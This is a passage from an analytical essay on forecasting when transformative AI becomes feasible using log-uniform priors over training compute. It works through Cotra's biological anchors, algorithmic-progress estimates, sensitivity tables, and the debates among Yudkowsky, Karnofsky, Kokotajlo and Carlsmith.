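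Neither total is exact. Crox's comparison puts growth at about 12 times a year against an expected 2.5, which matches the 0.4 orders of magnitude a year that Cotra's rates imply from 2025 on. The observed 3.6 times a year for physical compute is the product of separate trends in spending, prices and the length of runs. It is lower than the fivefold annual growth seen in the training runs themselves, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also reports. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) puts growth in effective training compute at more than ten times a year, excluding any gains made after the main training stage. Roughly one order of magnitude a year is a safe enough estimate for the recent past.

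Cotra had warned that she spent the least time on algorithmic progress. She relied mainly on a study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, which found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, had fallen 44-fold in seven years. This means the compute needed halved every 16 months, or efficiency grew 1.7 times a year. Cotra assumed a slower halving time of two to three years, partly because many researchers had worked directly on that benchmark, whereas nobody could yet measure progress towards a transformative model. Epoch AI later pointed out that the 16-month figure is sensitive to the benchmark and threshold chosen. Alexander thinks this is because matching AlexNet had become an easy task, with most of the simple improvements already made, while progress at the frontier was much faster.

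More recent estimates are closer together. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 forum post, lists three. Epoch AI finds that the training compute needed for a fixed level of performance halves about every eight months. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in 2025 that efficiency was growing about fourfold a year, and Hans Gundlach's research group inferred threefold growth from the prices of open models. The agreement is somewhat reassuring, but Amodei's figure is a guess and Gundlach's is based on the price of using models rather than the cost of training them.

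Faster growth had a large effect on existing forecasts. According to Alexander, Davidson's later model originally had a median of 2043 for AGI, and Crox's version gives about 2030. Growth rates account for only part of that change. In Crox's review, faster growth moved the date for full automation of the economy from 2040 to late 2034. The rest of the change came from a lower compute requirement, which Crox based on how much AI research existing systems could already automate.

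### The forecast for late 2026

If the observed growth rates continue for four more years, to the end of 2030, physical compute will grow by 2.2 orders of magnitude and effective compute by 4.1. At a threefold improvement per year, algorithms became about 730 times more efficient from 2020 to 2026, a gain of 2.9 orders of magnitude. A run of 10^27 FLOP is therefore equivalent to one of 10^29.9 FLOP using 2020 algorithms. The table uses bounds of 10^24 and 10^41 and a 20% reserve.

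| What the forecaster counts | Frontier (FLOP) | Growth by end of 2030 (OOMs) | Distance to upper bound (OOMs) | Chance that compute will be enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical compute only | 10^27 | 2.2 | 14.0 | 12% |
| Effective compute, with bounds that apply to 2026 methods | 10^27 | 4.1 | 14.0 | 23% |
| Effective compute, with bounds that apply to 2020 methods | 10^29.9 | 4.1 | 11.1 | 27% |

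Including algorithmic progress roughly doubles the forecast, mostly because growth after 2026 is faster and partly because the frontier starts higher. If growth matched what Alexander says Cotra and Davidson expected, the forecast in the last row would be 13%.

The 27% figure seems the most natural of the three. Cotra estimated the compute required with 2020 methods, so if evolution's computation was enough with those, better methods should need less. However, the algorithmic gains come from training language models, and it is far from clear that the same techniques would reduce the compute needed for a search resembling evolution by a factor of 730. Someone who doubts that they would has reason to choose a figure closer to 23%.

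All three also assume that physical compute keeps growing at 3.6 times a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that fivefold annual growth until 2030 would allow runs about 3,000 times larger than today's. A run that much larger than Grok 4's would use 1.5 × 10^30 FLOP, which would raise the physical-only forecast to 17%. But the largest known runs have fallen behind that pace. If physical compute only doubles each year while algorithms keep improving threefold, the 27% forecast falls to 20%.

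These prior probabilities are updated only on the failure of past training runs to produce transformative AI, not on what current AI systems can do. Shulman thought the rapid progress of language models supported a higher probability.

### Counting algorithmic progress twice

A forecaster can easily count the same improvement in methods twice, once in the compute requirement and once in the frontier. They might lower the bounds by 2.9 orders of magnitude because methods have improved since 2020, and then compare them with a frontier of 10^29.9 FLOP, which already includes that improvement. The upper bound is then 10^38.1 FLOP, only 8.3 orders of magnitude above the frontier, and the chance of success by the end of 2030 comes out at 33% instead of 27%. The mistake is hard to spot when the requirement and the frontier come from different sources. Recording which year's methods each figure refers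 to guards against it.

Gains made after the main training stage, such as teaching a model to reason or to use tools, raise a similar problem. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that effective compute grew by a factor of 10^5 to 10^6 between GPT-2 and GPT-4, and closer to 10^7 with these later gains included. A forecaster can include or exclude them, but has to define the compute requirement the same way. When the prior covers seventeen orders of magnitude, one extra order of magnitude of effective compute adds about five percentage points to the forecast probability.

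A less obvious kind of double counting arises because algorithmic progress depends partly on compute. Shulman pointed out that a bigger budget pays for more experiments, which lead to better algorithms, and that some efficiency gains are available only to developers who can afford a very large model. These gains look like software progress but would not have happened without the extra hardware.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested how much algorithmic progress depends on scale. An earlier study estimated that better algorithms made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.5 times a year. Gundlach and colleagues removed important innovations from small models one at a time and found that these innovations together explained less than a tenfold gain. From other studies, they estimated that the remaining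 innovations added less than another tenfold. The combined gain at small scale is therefore under 100 times, or at most about 1.5 times a year. Further experiments at different scales suggested that most of the gap between the two estimates came from algorithms whose efficiency gains grow with the size of the training run.

Multiplying 3.6 by 3.0 may still describe the recent past correctly, because both trends occurred together, but projecting them separately is risky. Suppose physical compute stopped growing at 10^27 FLOP. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, effective compute would still grow by 1.9 orders of magnitude in four years, and the chance of success would be 12%. If they improved only 1.5 times a year, as Gundlach and colleagues found for small models, the chance would be about 5%. Algorithms designed for large runs could well yield larger gains than that at 10^27 FLOP,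 so the chance is probably between 5% and 12%.

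## How much the answer depends on the bounds

Critics of the log-uniform prior say that its bounds are arbitrary and that they determine the forecast. If both are true, the forecast only reflects the forecasters' own assumptions. Forecasters can calculate how much the result depends on the bounds. Whether the bounds are arbitrary depends on how much we can learn about AI from biology, which people have debated since 2021.

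### Changing one input at a time

The first row of the table uses bounds of 10^24 and 10^41, a frontier of 10^27, and three more orders of magnitude of growth. Every other row changes one of these inputs. Each percentage is the chance that the growth will bring enough compute for transformative AI.

| Change | Nothing reserved | 20% reserved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.4% | 16.4% |
| Upper bound of 10^35 | 37.5% | 27.9% |
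| Upper bound of 10^45 | 16.7% | 12.9% |
| Upper bound of 10^60 | 9.1% | 7.1% |
| Lower bound of 10^11 | 21.4% | 14.0% |
| Lower bound of 10^21 | 21.4% | 15.8% |
| Lower bound of 10^27 | 21.4% | 17.1% |
| Lower bound of 10^29 | 8.3% | 6.7% |
| Lower bound of 10^31 | 0% | 0% |
| Growth of two orders of magnitude | 14.3% | 11.0% |
| Growth of four orders of magnitude | 28.6% | 21.9% |

Raising the lower bound from 10^11 to 10^27 changes the forecast by at most three percentage points, but raising it further to 10^31 reduces the forecast to zero. The upper bound has a steadier effect. With 20% reserved, raising the upper bound by four orders of magnitude changes the forecast by 3.5 points, while one order of magnitude more or less growth changes it by 5.5.

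### Why the lower bound cancels out

If forecasters reserve no probability for outcomes outside the range, a lower bound that frontier training runs have already passed has no effect, because they all spread the same total probability over the same fourteen remaining orders of magnitude.

With 20% reserved, the lower bound still has a small effect. If the prior starts at 10^21 FLOP, six of its twenty orders of magnitude have already been tried without success, which raises the reserved probability from 20% to 26%. The reserved probability rises to 23% if the prior starts at 10^24 and stays at 20% if it starts at the frontier. Even a prior that started at 10^11 FLOP, about what a fruit fly's brain performs in a minute, would give a forecast of 14%.

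None of this applies to a lower bound above the frontier. A forecaster who is sure that transformative AI needs at least 10^31 FLOP gives the next three orders of magnitude no chance of producing it, and does not update on failures along the way. Once the frontier reaches 10^31, the lower bound no longer affects the forecast, and they give the next order of magnitude a 10% chance, as they would have if they had started at 10^24 with nothing reserved.

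### How far the upper bound moves the forecast

If no probability is reserved, the forecast is the growth in compute divided by the distance from the frontier to the upper bound, both in orders of magnitude, which is 3/14 in the first row. The forecast would halve if the upper bound were 10^55, twice as far from the frontier, and double if it were 10^34.

Most disputes about how much computation evolution did therefore have only a moderate effect on the forecast. Shulman and Bostrom's range, from about 3 × 10^38 to 3 × 10^51 FLOP, spans thirteen orders of magnitude, but moving from the bottom to the top lowers the forecast only from 26% to 12%, about a factor of two. The 2 × 10^40 FLOP that Ahuja and Schmidt suggest would raise the forecast only from 21% to 23%.

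The larger jump to 37.5%, for an upper bound of 10^35, comes mostly from how the forecaster treats the probability above that bound. The original prior put 35% of the probability between 10^35 and 10^41. A forecaster who lowers the bound and reserves nothing moves all of that 35% below 10^35. If they instead keep it in reserve, the forecast for the next three orders of magnitude stays at 21.4%. The upper bound and the reserved probability are therefore one judgement about how much probability lies far above the frontier. Someone who lowers the bound without raising the reserve has become more confident that transformative AI is within reach, and should have a reason for it.

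The upper bound has more effect on long-range forecasts. With 20% reserved, the chance that enough compute is available passes 50% at about 10^32.4 FLOP for an upper bound of 10^35, at 10^36.1 for 10^41 and at 10^38.6 for 10^45. If effective compute kept growing by one order of magnitude a year, it would reach these levels in 2032, 2036 and 2038. At the 0.4 orders of magnitude a year that Cotra expected, it would reach them in about 2040, 2049 and 2056. The growth rate matters at least as much as the bound, which fits Alexander's finding that growth, and above all algorithmic progress, caused far more of the error in Cotra's forecast than her anchors did. Astral Codex Ten recounts that Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research had criticised her model for using single values for quantities such as algorithmic efficiency. The same criticism applies to any log-uniform forecast that uses only one growth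 rate.

### Choosing the reserved probability

Nobody can measure the reserved probability, and it matters about as much as the upper bound:

| Reserved at the start | Reserved after runs of 10^27 FLOP failed | Chance for the next three orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 21.4% |
| 10% | 11.9% | 18.9% |
| 20% | 23.3% | 16.4% |
| 50% | 54.8% | 9.7% |

Another compute model in Davidson's report includes an evolutionary hypothesis that gives AGI only a 50% chance of arriving by the time the largest training run uses as much compute as evolution did. Davidson does not literally believe that hypothesis, but applying its 50% here would cut his forecast from 20% to about 10%.

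Davidson's final forecast also gives an initial 10% weight to AGI being impossible, or 20% in the low-end version. Open Philanthropy's copy of the report lists these weights. A forecaster who set aside 20% for requirements above the bound, and then 10% of the remainder for impossibility, would reserve 28% in total, and the forecast would be 14.6%. This is correct only if the first 20% does not already cover impossibility.

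Cotra reserves a 10% probability for the case in which no amount of compute, not even 10^70 FLOP, would be enough to train transformative AI with the ideas of 2020. Kokotajlo gives two ways this could happen in a comment on *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021), Holden Karnofsky's defence of Cotra's report. Intelligence might depend on some special design that a brute-force search would never find, or developers might lack suitable data and training environments. Kokotajlo guesses that about half of the 10% is for data, and suggests that anyone who worries more about data should enter a higher figure, such as 25%. Cotra's spreadsheet also lets the user reduce this probability over time, for example from 10% in 2025 to 3% in 2100, as researchers find new methods.

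Kokotajlo was answering a commenter who had built tests for language models and thought data deserved as much analysis as compute. The commenter doubted anyone could tell how much text a model would need to become generally competent. Physics textbooks contain the answers to their exercises, so learning physics would help a model predict the text, but nobody knew whether existing text was enough to teach a model physics.

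Karnofsky called this one of the most compelling objections to Cotra's report, stronger than the ones he had set out to answer. He still expected developers to solve the problem, because once compute is plentiful they would spend their money and effort on whatever else holds them back. That seems right over several decades, but less reassuring for the next three orders of magnitude, which may take only a few years. A forecaster who expects data to be a serious obstacle should reserve more than 10%.

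### The objection that biology supplies no bounds

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2021), one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, argues in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* that none of the biological figures above is useful. He presents the argument as a series of imagined conversations with forecasters, beginning with Moravec in 1988.

Moravec estimated that the brain performs 10^13 operations per second and predicted human-level AI for about 2010, when he expected supercomputers to reach that speed. They reached it in 2008, but human-level AI did not follow. Yudkowsky thinks the date depends on how much compute is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much compute they need at each level of knowledge. Moravec could graph the available compute, but the brain gives only one data point about the compute needed, and that point comes from a process that works nothing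 like engineering.

Yudkowsky's main argument is an analogy between computation and electric power. The brain uses about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AGI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because brains and chips use energy so differently. He thinks they use computation just as differently, but that this is harder to notice because we know so little about how a brain or a future AGI computes.

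This is a good argument against using a biological figure as a central estimate, but a much weaker one against using it as an upper bound. Imitating the brain would not let a computer run on the brain's wattage, but it would let the computer perform the same calculations in roughly the same number of operations, provided the estimate of those operations is right. If enough computation of a certain kind once produced intelligence, repeating it should do so again.

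Yudkowsky also thinks the evolution figure is far too high, and that this was obvious in advance. He recalls someone on the internet calculating in about 2006 that evolution had taken 10^43 operations, and concluding that AGI was a long way off. He found the number absurd because the appeal of rerunning evolution was that it required no idea of how to design a mind, and people were bound to learn something about that. The figure can still serve as the upper bound of a log-uniform prior, because an upper bound only has to be a number that is sure to be too high.

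Yudkowsky's imagined opponent from Open Philanthropy makes a similar point about Cotra's neural network estimates. Either her method would work with roughly the compute she says, which makes her figures a soft upper bound, or it might need far more, in which case they are not predictably too high. Yudkowsky admits that there is "some justice to that" and separates two claims: that one can learn very little from biological estimates about when AGI will arrive, and that Cotra's dates seem too late given his own view of AI. He also doubts that her method would work at all. He suspected that a GPT model scaled up to the size of a brain would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3. According to Astral Codex Ten, the relation between scale and performance has mostly held since then. This weakens his doubt, but it isn't a clean test because developers have also changed their training methods.

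For readers who insist on using biology, Yudkowsky proposes "a spectrum between two bad anchors". With the knowledge of 1960, the way to AGI that needed the least compute might have been an evolutionary tournament between programs, at 10^43 operations. Gradient descent moved the requirement about ten orders of magnitude towards that of a single brain, and later ideas will move it further. It would be a mistake to take 10^33 FLOP literally as a new upper bound, because evolution is known to have produced general intelligence and gradient descent at 10^33 FLOP is not known to have done so. That bound would give the next three orders of magnitude a 50% chance, with no probability reserved for values outside the bounds. But Yudkowsky is right that the upper bound should fall as methods improve, and a forecaster who leaves it at 10^41 is ignoring this.

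### Bounding and pinpointing

Karnofsky agreed with much of the criticism. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he says developers almost certainly will not build transformative AI the way Cotra's model describes. He finds her calculation useful because it shows when even a very wasteful method becomes affordable. By then, he expects, somebody will probably have succeeded with that method or a cheaper one.

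He draws loose limits from this. He thinks the probability of transformative AI by 2036 is at least 10%, and he has little sympathy for estimates above 50%. For 2060, his own estimate is 50%, and he finds anything from 25% to 75% defensible. For 2100, his estimate is two in three, and he could accept anything from one in three to about 90%. These ranges are too wide to single out any of the forecasts in the table of bounds, but they support giving a few more orders of magnitude a chance of success that is neither negligible nor close to certain.

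Karnofsky replied to Yudkowsky that he would take an estimate based on watts seriously if AI performance rose steadily with the power used for computing, if AI had become roughly insect-like at insect levels of power and was now approaching the brain's level, and if no better measure were available. Computation comes much closer to meeting these conditions. He could not see how the figure of 10^43 operations could be irrelevant, since people can probably use computation at least as intelligently as evolution did, but he did not object to rejecting it as a median.

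One commenter objected that evolution and human research search for intelligence along different paths, so the length of one path is little guide to the length of the other. They accepted that a full simulation of evolution would give an upper bound, but thought it too large and too uncertain to affect a forecast. Karnofsky replied that even when two processes are very different, what one needed can be a reasonable guess at the most the other will need.

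Another critic in the 2021 exchanges pressed the objection by asking whether the argument would change if the estimate for evolution were 10^60 operations instead of 10^43. The critic thought it would not, and concluded that the number was irrelevant to the argument. Under a log-uniform prior, however, the number does matter. If no probability is reserved for outcomes outside the bounds, the chance that the requirement falls within the next three orders of magnitude is 19% with an upper bound of 10^43 and 9% with 10^60. The critic conceded that this would be a meaningful difference, but denied that a bound on evolution can constrain a different method, since neural networks might level off and never reach AGI, however much compute they get.

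The compute requirement is not tied to any one method, so the upper bound would hold even if neural networks failed. But the bound does not show how far below it the requirement lies. A defender of the prior argued that one slow method is often a useful clue to the speed of others, because improvements such as a drop from 10^40 steps to 10^30 are routine in computer science. The defender was thinking mainly of well-defined mathematical problems and admitted having much less evidence from machine learning.

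### Bounds that move as ideas improve

Kokotajlo objected that Cotra's model already has the spectrum Yudkowsky recommends, and shifts probability from the evolution end towards the lifetime end as new ideas arrive. He thought the shift was too slow, because Cotra's halving time of two to three years seemed right to him for ordinary progress but too long once he counted the important ideas that arrive about once a decade.

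Yudkowsky doubts that a steady rate of efficiency gains can represent ideas like deep learning. If efficiency doubles every two to three years, he argues, researchers with only the methods of 2006 should have been able to match AlphaGo with 8 to 16 times its compute. Deep learning had barely begun in 2006, and he thinks they obviously could not have done so. A faster average rate would raise the multiple but would not fully answer his objection, because some methods improve little however much compute is added.

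A log-uniform prior can represent the effect of a breakthrough, but it cannot predict one. Suppose a new method cuts the compute requirement by a factor of a thousand across the whole range. If the bounds are still measured in compute using the older methods, this is equivalent to moving the frontier up by three orders of magnitude, so the breakthrough has a 16% chance of bringing transformative AI within reach. A forecast that projects only steady progress omits this possibility, and it is too low if breakthroughs are common and the growth rate does not already include them.

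### The argument since 2025

Yudkowsky returned to the subject in a forum discussion in 2025, when most forecasts had moved to well before Cotra's 2050. He thought that events had clearly vindicated his critique and that nobody could build anything sound on her model. Kokotajlo, by then well known for forecasting early AGI, said he had done so by changing each parameter in Cotra's spreadsheet to a value he thought more accurate, which gave a median of around 2030.

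Yudkowsky replied that if the same model can produce 2030 or 2050, forecasters might as well admit that they start with an intuition and then look for parameters to match it. Kokotajlo remembered the reverse, that the model had changed his intuitions, but he agreed that intuitions play a central part and said he would make this clearer in future.

In 2026, a LessWrong writer sided with Yudkowsky in a reply to Alexander. The writer accepts that rough estimates often work. If someone multiplies five guesses that are each off by a factor of two, the errors partly cancel, and the result is typically off by less than a factor of five. But this fails when one of the guesses is unrelated to the quantity in question, and averaging several such estimates only hides the problem.

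The reply's main example is worms, which account for more than 90% of Cotra's evolution estimate even though what individual worms compute seems irrelevant to how humans evolved. Alexander had pointed out that the highest and lowest anchors cancel out in Cotra's model. The reply compares this to an economist whose forecast allows for both the second coming of Christ and the arrival of helpful aliens. Their effects might cancel out in the average, but a prime minister would still distrust the rest of the forecast.

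The comparison is unfair because an upper bound is meant to be extreme. If worms account for 90% of the total, leaving them out lowers the bound by one order of magnitude and raises the forecast from 21.4% to 23.1%. But the author is right about the defence from cancellation, and a log-uniform prior is in a worse position here than Cotra's model. Her model had a plausible middle estimate that could support the forecast without the extremes, while the log-uniform prior has only its end points, and the frontier has already replaced the lower one.

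The reply also disputes Alexander's view that no new paradigm has appeared since 2020, pointing to models that use more computation when answering. This helped AI to keep improving even though GPT-5 took less than about ten times as much training compute as GPT-4. Earlier generations of GPT had each taken about a hundred times as much as the last. Another commenter thought the change less important, because this extra computation soon becomes more expensive than hiring people. Either way, a forecast based on training compute can miss a source of progress even if its upper bound is sound.

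### What remains of the charge

Yudkowsky suspects that forecasters choose parameters to fit their intuitions. This is harder to sustain against a log-uniform prior than against Cotra's model, because the prior has fewer parameters. A sceptic who wants a forecast below 5% for the next three orders of magnitude would need an upper bound above 10^87 FLOP with nothing reserved, or a reserve of more than 73% with the bound at 10^41. An optimist who wants a forecast above 50% would need an upper bound below 10^33 and no reserve. Almost anyone choosing such numbers would notice that they had to be justified.

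Even within those extremes, reasonable people could choose an upper bound from 10^38 to 10^51 and a reserve from 10% to 50%, which gives forecasts from about 6% to 24%. Reporting 16% as if the method were precise to two digits would be misleading.

A more serious objection is that the lower bound may lie above the frontier. A sceptic who thinks that transformative AI has to learn from tasks lasting months or years might put the minimum at 10^31 FLOP, and would then give it no chance of arriving within the next three orders of magnitude of compute. The estimates for one human lifetime and for all of evolution don't refute this, because they are equally compatible with a requirement of 10^29 or 10^35 FLOP. A forecaster who sets the lower bound at the frontier assumes that the sceptic is wrong. Someone who gives the sceptic's view a one-in-three chance, and otherwise accepts the 16% forecast,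 should lower it to about 11%.

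## Whether the probability should be flat between the bounds

Two forecasters who agree on both bounds can still make very different forecasts if they spread the probability between those bounds differently. Scale invariance supports a flat spread for someone who knows nothing about the middle of the range. People who debated Cotra's report on internet forums around 2021 thought they knew something about the middle, and they disagreed about whether a flat prior still made sense.

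### What a slow method reveals about faster ones

In the comments on Karnofsky's reply to Yudkowsky, a defender of the log-uniform prior stated it as a general rule. If 10^43 FLOP is enough for some task and 10^23 is not, then before any other evidence there is a 50% chance that 10^33 is enough, because the exponent 33 is halfway between 23 and 43.

A critic was surprised that anyone would accept this rule for algorithms in general. Suppose the only known method needs Y times more computation than is available. The rule implies a 50% chance that some other method needs only √Y times more, which here would cut the shortfall from a factor of 10^20 to 10^10. The critic thought counterexamples were easy to find, and asked whether the rule would also apply to the energy density of fuel for interstellar travel. The defender replied that it was a good rule of thumb for numbers in general, even for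 the mass of a random object in the universe.

The rule also gives a 20% chance that four more orders of magnitude would be enough, and the critic thought an evolutionary search on that scale would almost certainly fail. But the defender's 20% covers every method that developers might find, not only evolutionary searches that need less compute.

The critic still saw no link between how much compute one method needs and how much others need. Programmers often make an algorithm ten times faster by refining it, but speedups of ten or twenty orders of magnitude usually come from a different kind of algorithm.

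The defender's own intuitions were not quite flat either. The defender once said that an unknown number is much more likely to lie between 10^11 and 10^16 than between 10^26 and 10^31. Both ranges span five orders of magnitude, so a log-uniform prior that covers them gives them the same probability.

Known algorithms provide a rough test of the rule. Each problem in the table is sized so that an obvious slow method needs around 10^40 steps. The minimum is the number of steps it takes to read the input or, for the secret key, to try one key. The last column shows where a better method falls between the minimum and the slow method on a logarithmic scale, so a low percentage means the better method needs far fewer steps than the slow one. If the rule described these problems well, the percentages would be spread fairly evenly from 0% to 100%.

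| Problem | Minimum | Better method | Slow method | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Determinant of a 35 × 35 matrix | 10^3.1 | 10^4.5 | 10^41.5 | 4% |
| Product of two numbers with 10^20 digits each | 10^20.3 | 10^22 | 10^40 | 9% |
| Permanent of a 35 × 35 matrix | 10^3.1 | 10^12.1 | 10^41.5 | 23% |
| Shortest tour of 35 cities | 10^2.8 | 10^13.6 | 10^39.7 | 29% |
| Prime factors of an 80-digit number | 10^1.9 | 10^13.5 | 10^40 | 30% |
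| Product of two matrices with 2 × 10^13 rows each (Strassen's method) | 10^27 | 10^37.4 | 10^40 | 80% |
| A 128-bit key for the AES cipher (an attack from 2011) | 1 | 10^38 | 10^38.5 | 99% |

The better method is below the halfway mark in five of the seven cases, so a 50% chance of getting that far looks reasonable, perhaps even cautious. But the positions are not evenly spread, since none falls between 30% and 80%. The determinant and the permanent are a good example for the critic. Their formulas differ only in some plus and minus signs, and the slow method needs the same amount of computation for both, yet the amounts needed by the better methods differ by more than seven orders of magnitude.

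Seven hand-picked problems can't settle the question, especially since textbooks favour problems with clever solutions. These problems also have exact definitions, which "build a transformative AI" lacks. Still, large savings often come all at once. *Will AGI surprise the world?*, a forum post, notes that a single breakthrough sometimes makes a computation faster by 20 orders of magnitude. If AI research works like that, the requirement is more likely to be far below the evolution figure or close to it, and less likely to be in between.

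Cotton-Barratt expected probability to cluster at the upper bound for any problem with a known slow solution. If a repetitive method is sure to work at a difficulty of 100,000 and nobody knows whether a quicker one exists, the probability is roughly flat below 100,000, with a spike at 100,000 for the case in which nobody finds a quicker method. He also described the opposite case, in which a task has a predictable part of difficulty 1,000 and a part of unknown difficulty, so all the probability lies above 1,000 and much of it may lie just above.

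For training compute, the spike would be at 10^41 FLOP. A forecaster might give 20% to the possibility that nothing works much better than repeating evolution, and spread the other 80% evenly over the orders of magnitude from 10^24 to 10^41. If training runs have reached 10^27 FLOP without success, the chance that the next three orders of magnitude will be enough is 16%. Reserving 20% for requirements above the bound gives the same answer, because in both cases the 20% lies beyond those three orders of magnitude. The two forecasts differ only when a training run reaches 10^41 FLOP, which the forecaster with the spike expects to be enough.

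A cluster of probability near the lower bound matters less than it once did, because the natural place for it was just above lifetime compute and the largest training runs have already passed most of that region.

### A separate peak for each method

Another commenter objected to Kokotajlo's spreading probability evenly from the largest runs of the time up to evolution compute. The commenter thought the probability for brute-force evolution should form a bell curve around the compute such a search is likely to need. For instance, an evolutionary search with only 10 to 100 agents has a chance of success much closer to zero than to the 4% that an even spread implied.

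Kokotajlo agreed about brute-force evolution. His even spread was a first attempt at a distribution covering all methods, and he thought it would be better to list the methods and give each its own bell curve, which is roughly what Cotra did. But he cautioned that the combined distribution can be trusted only to the extent that the list is complete. Someone who suspects that the list omits important methods has a reason to distrust the low probabilities between the distribution's peaks.

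Kokotajlo and the commenter also disagreed about what developers could do with more than lifetime compute. With a thousand times as much, developers could train a thousand brain-sized models for a lifetime each, varying the design to look for whatever evolution built into the brain. The commenter thought a search that small would succeed only if larger models had already supplied most of what was missing. He or she compared the developers to a company with a printer that can place single atoms, a thousand attempts, and no good idea of how to build useful self-replicating robots. Kokotajlo accepted the reasoning but had different intuitions about how hard the remaining problem was.

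Under a log-uniform prior, going from one design to ten raises the chance of success as much as going from a million to ten million. This is sensible if nobody knows even roughly how many designs a search would have to try. But if the commenter is right that a few hundred attempts would almost never be enough, the prior gives small searches too high a chance of success.

Cotra's mixture is the most developed list of methods, and its result is fairly close to the log-uniform prior. Its median is roughly 10^35 FLOP, according to Kokotajlo's *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* (2021). A log-uniform prior from 10^24 to 10^41 FLOP that, like Cotra's mixture, reserves 10% for the case in which no amount is enough has a median of 10^33.4. It gives a 58% chance that 10^35 FLOP would be enough, compared with her 50%. Combined with her projections of available compute, the mixture gave a 10% chance of transformative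 AI by 2031 and almost 80% by 2100, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*.

The mixture has more detail than the flat prior, but its peaks are not independent. The three neural network hypotheses all use the same estimate of how much computation the brain performs. If the brain performs ten times as much as Cotra thought, all three medians rise by about two orders of magnitude. Forecasters should therefore trust the mixture's shape only if they trust that estimate.

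A reasonable compromise is to weight the list by how complete it seems and spread the rest of the probability evenly. A single bell curve in log compute can roughly stand in for Cotra's mixture, with her median, her 10% probability that no amount is enough, and a standard deviation of four orders of magnitude. From a frontier of 10^27, this curve gives a 9% chance that the next three orders of magnitude will be enough, while the log-uniform prior, with the same 10% reserved, gives 19%. A forecaster who now weights the two equally gets 14%.

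### Eighty percent within twelve orders of magnitude

Kokotajlo thought Cotra's distribution put too much probability on very high requirements. In *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, he imagines that computers became a trillion times faster in 2016, so that DeepMind could have spent 10^35 FLOP on a system like AlphaStar instead of 10^23. He then describes five projects that developers could try with ideas from 2020.

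One of Kokotajlo's five projects trains a network the size of a human brain on 30,000 video games, which takes about 10^34 FLOP. Another gives a language model far larger than GPT-3 a library of functions and lets thousands of versions of the system compete. A third reruns evolution in a virtual world the size of a planet. This would have to use a millionth of Cotra's 10^41 FLOP, so Kokotajlo proposes starting with large-brained land animals and rewarding them for solving puzzles. The fourth uses evolutionary search to improve engineering designs, and the fifth simulates brains from incomplete scans.

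Kokotajlo gave a 90% chance that having 12 orders of magnitude more compute in 2020 would have led to something transformative within five years, where Cotra's distribution implied about 50%. He calculated that an answer of 80% would move her median date from about 2050 to about 2040.

In a later exchange with Carlsmith, he added that someone who is 80% sure that twelve more orders of magnitude would be enough should be at least 40% sure that six would be. Carlsmith objected that this amounted to a log-uniform distribution over the twelve, which is a much stronger claim than saying the distribution should not peak sharply near the twelfth.

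Kokotajlo answered by drawing the least spiky distribution he could with 80% of its probability within twelve orders of magnitude, and it still fell steeply beyond that point. The table, which starts from a frontier of 10^23 FLOP, shows why. Its second row follows Carlsmith's view as Kokotajlo reconstructed it by adjusting Cotra's distribution.

| Distribution | 10^23 to 10^29 | 10^29 to 10^35 | Above 10^35 | No amount is enough |
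|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% within twelve orders of magnitude, 30% within six | 30% | 50% | 10% | 10% |
| Carlsmith | 25% | 40% | 25% | 10% |
| Log-uniform up to 10^41, 10% reserved | 30% | 30% | 30% | 10% |

In the top row, each order of magnitude just below 10^35 has a probability of about 8%. If the 10% above 10^35 is spread evenly over the next six orders of magnitude, each has less than 2%. A forecaster with these beliefs distinguishes sharply between 10^34.5 and 10^35.5 FLOP, although nobody has experience with training runs at either scale. To avoid this sudden drop, they have to move probability down into the first six orders of magnitude or up beyond the twelfth.

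Carlsmith put most of his probability in the upper half of the twelve orders of magnitude. He could do this without creating a sharp drop in the distribution because his total for the twelve was 65%. He accepted something close to Kokotajlo's claim for people whose total is 80%, and Kokotajlo agreed that people with a lower total don't have to accept it. That left them little to disagree about on the shape of the distribution.

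Carlsmith and Kokotajlo still disagreed more about dates. Carlsmith gave a 20% chance that AI systems with advanced capabilities that make plans and understand their strategic situation would exist by 2030, and Kokotajlo gave 50%. Kokotajlo thought this gap made little difference to what people should do, but Carlsmith thought it might make a lot. Carlsmith also cited DeepMind's finding that a larger version of its Gopher language model was often no better at mathematics and logical reasoning. That evidence is out of date, since later models became very good at mathematics, though better training methods contributed as well as scale.

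Although Carlsmith resisted the log-uniform prior, his numbers are within ten percentage points of it in every column. The remaining difference could start to matter now, because the frontier, measured by 2020 methods, is at about 10^29.9 FLOP and has already passed the first six orders of magnitude. If we apply Carlsmith's distribution to transformative AI, a somewhat different target from his, and rule out the first column, the chance that the requirement is between 10^29 and 10^35 becomes 53%, compared with 43% under the log-uniform prior.

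Another dispute was about how a distribution should change if someone accepts Kokotajlo's argument that 10^35 FLOP would be enough. The simplest response is to remove the probability above 10^35 and scale up the rest in proportion. With the log-uniform prior in the table, this would raise the probability of each order of magnitude below 10^35 from 5% to 8.3%.

Another commenter replied that this needs a further assumption. Write k for an order of magnitude and e for the new argument. By Bayes' rule, the new probability that the requirement lies in k is proportional to

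P(k) × P(e | k).

A flat prior therefore stays flat below 10^35 only if we are equally likely to find the argument wherever the requirement lies. The commenter doubted this. A requirement just above the compute used in present runs would probably mean that something radically unexpected had happened, and an argument about huge budgets is hardly relevant to that. If the lowest three orders of magnitude stayed at 5% each, the other nine would rise to 9.4% each.

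Kokotajlo replied that an argument for 10^35 FLOP being enough is nearly as strong for 10^34, and only slightly weaker again for 10^33. The argument should therefore also lower the probability just below 10^35, which leaves more for the bottom of the range. The commenter accepted that the distribution should taper, and thought the probability of the lowest requirements should rise by somewhere between nothing and a proportional increase. That seems right, and it means a forecaster should be wary of lowering the upper bound in response to an argument while keeping the probability flat below it.

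### Priors with no upper bound

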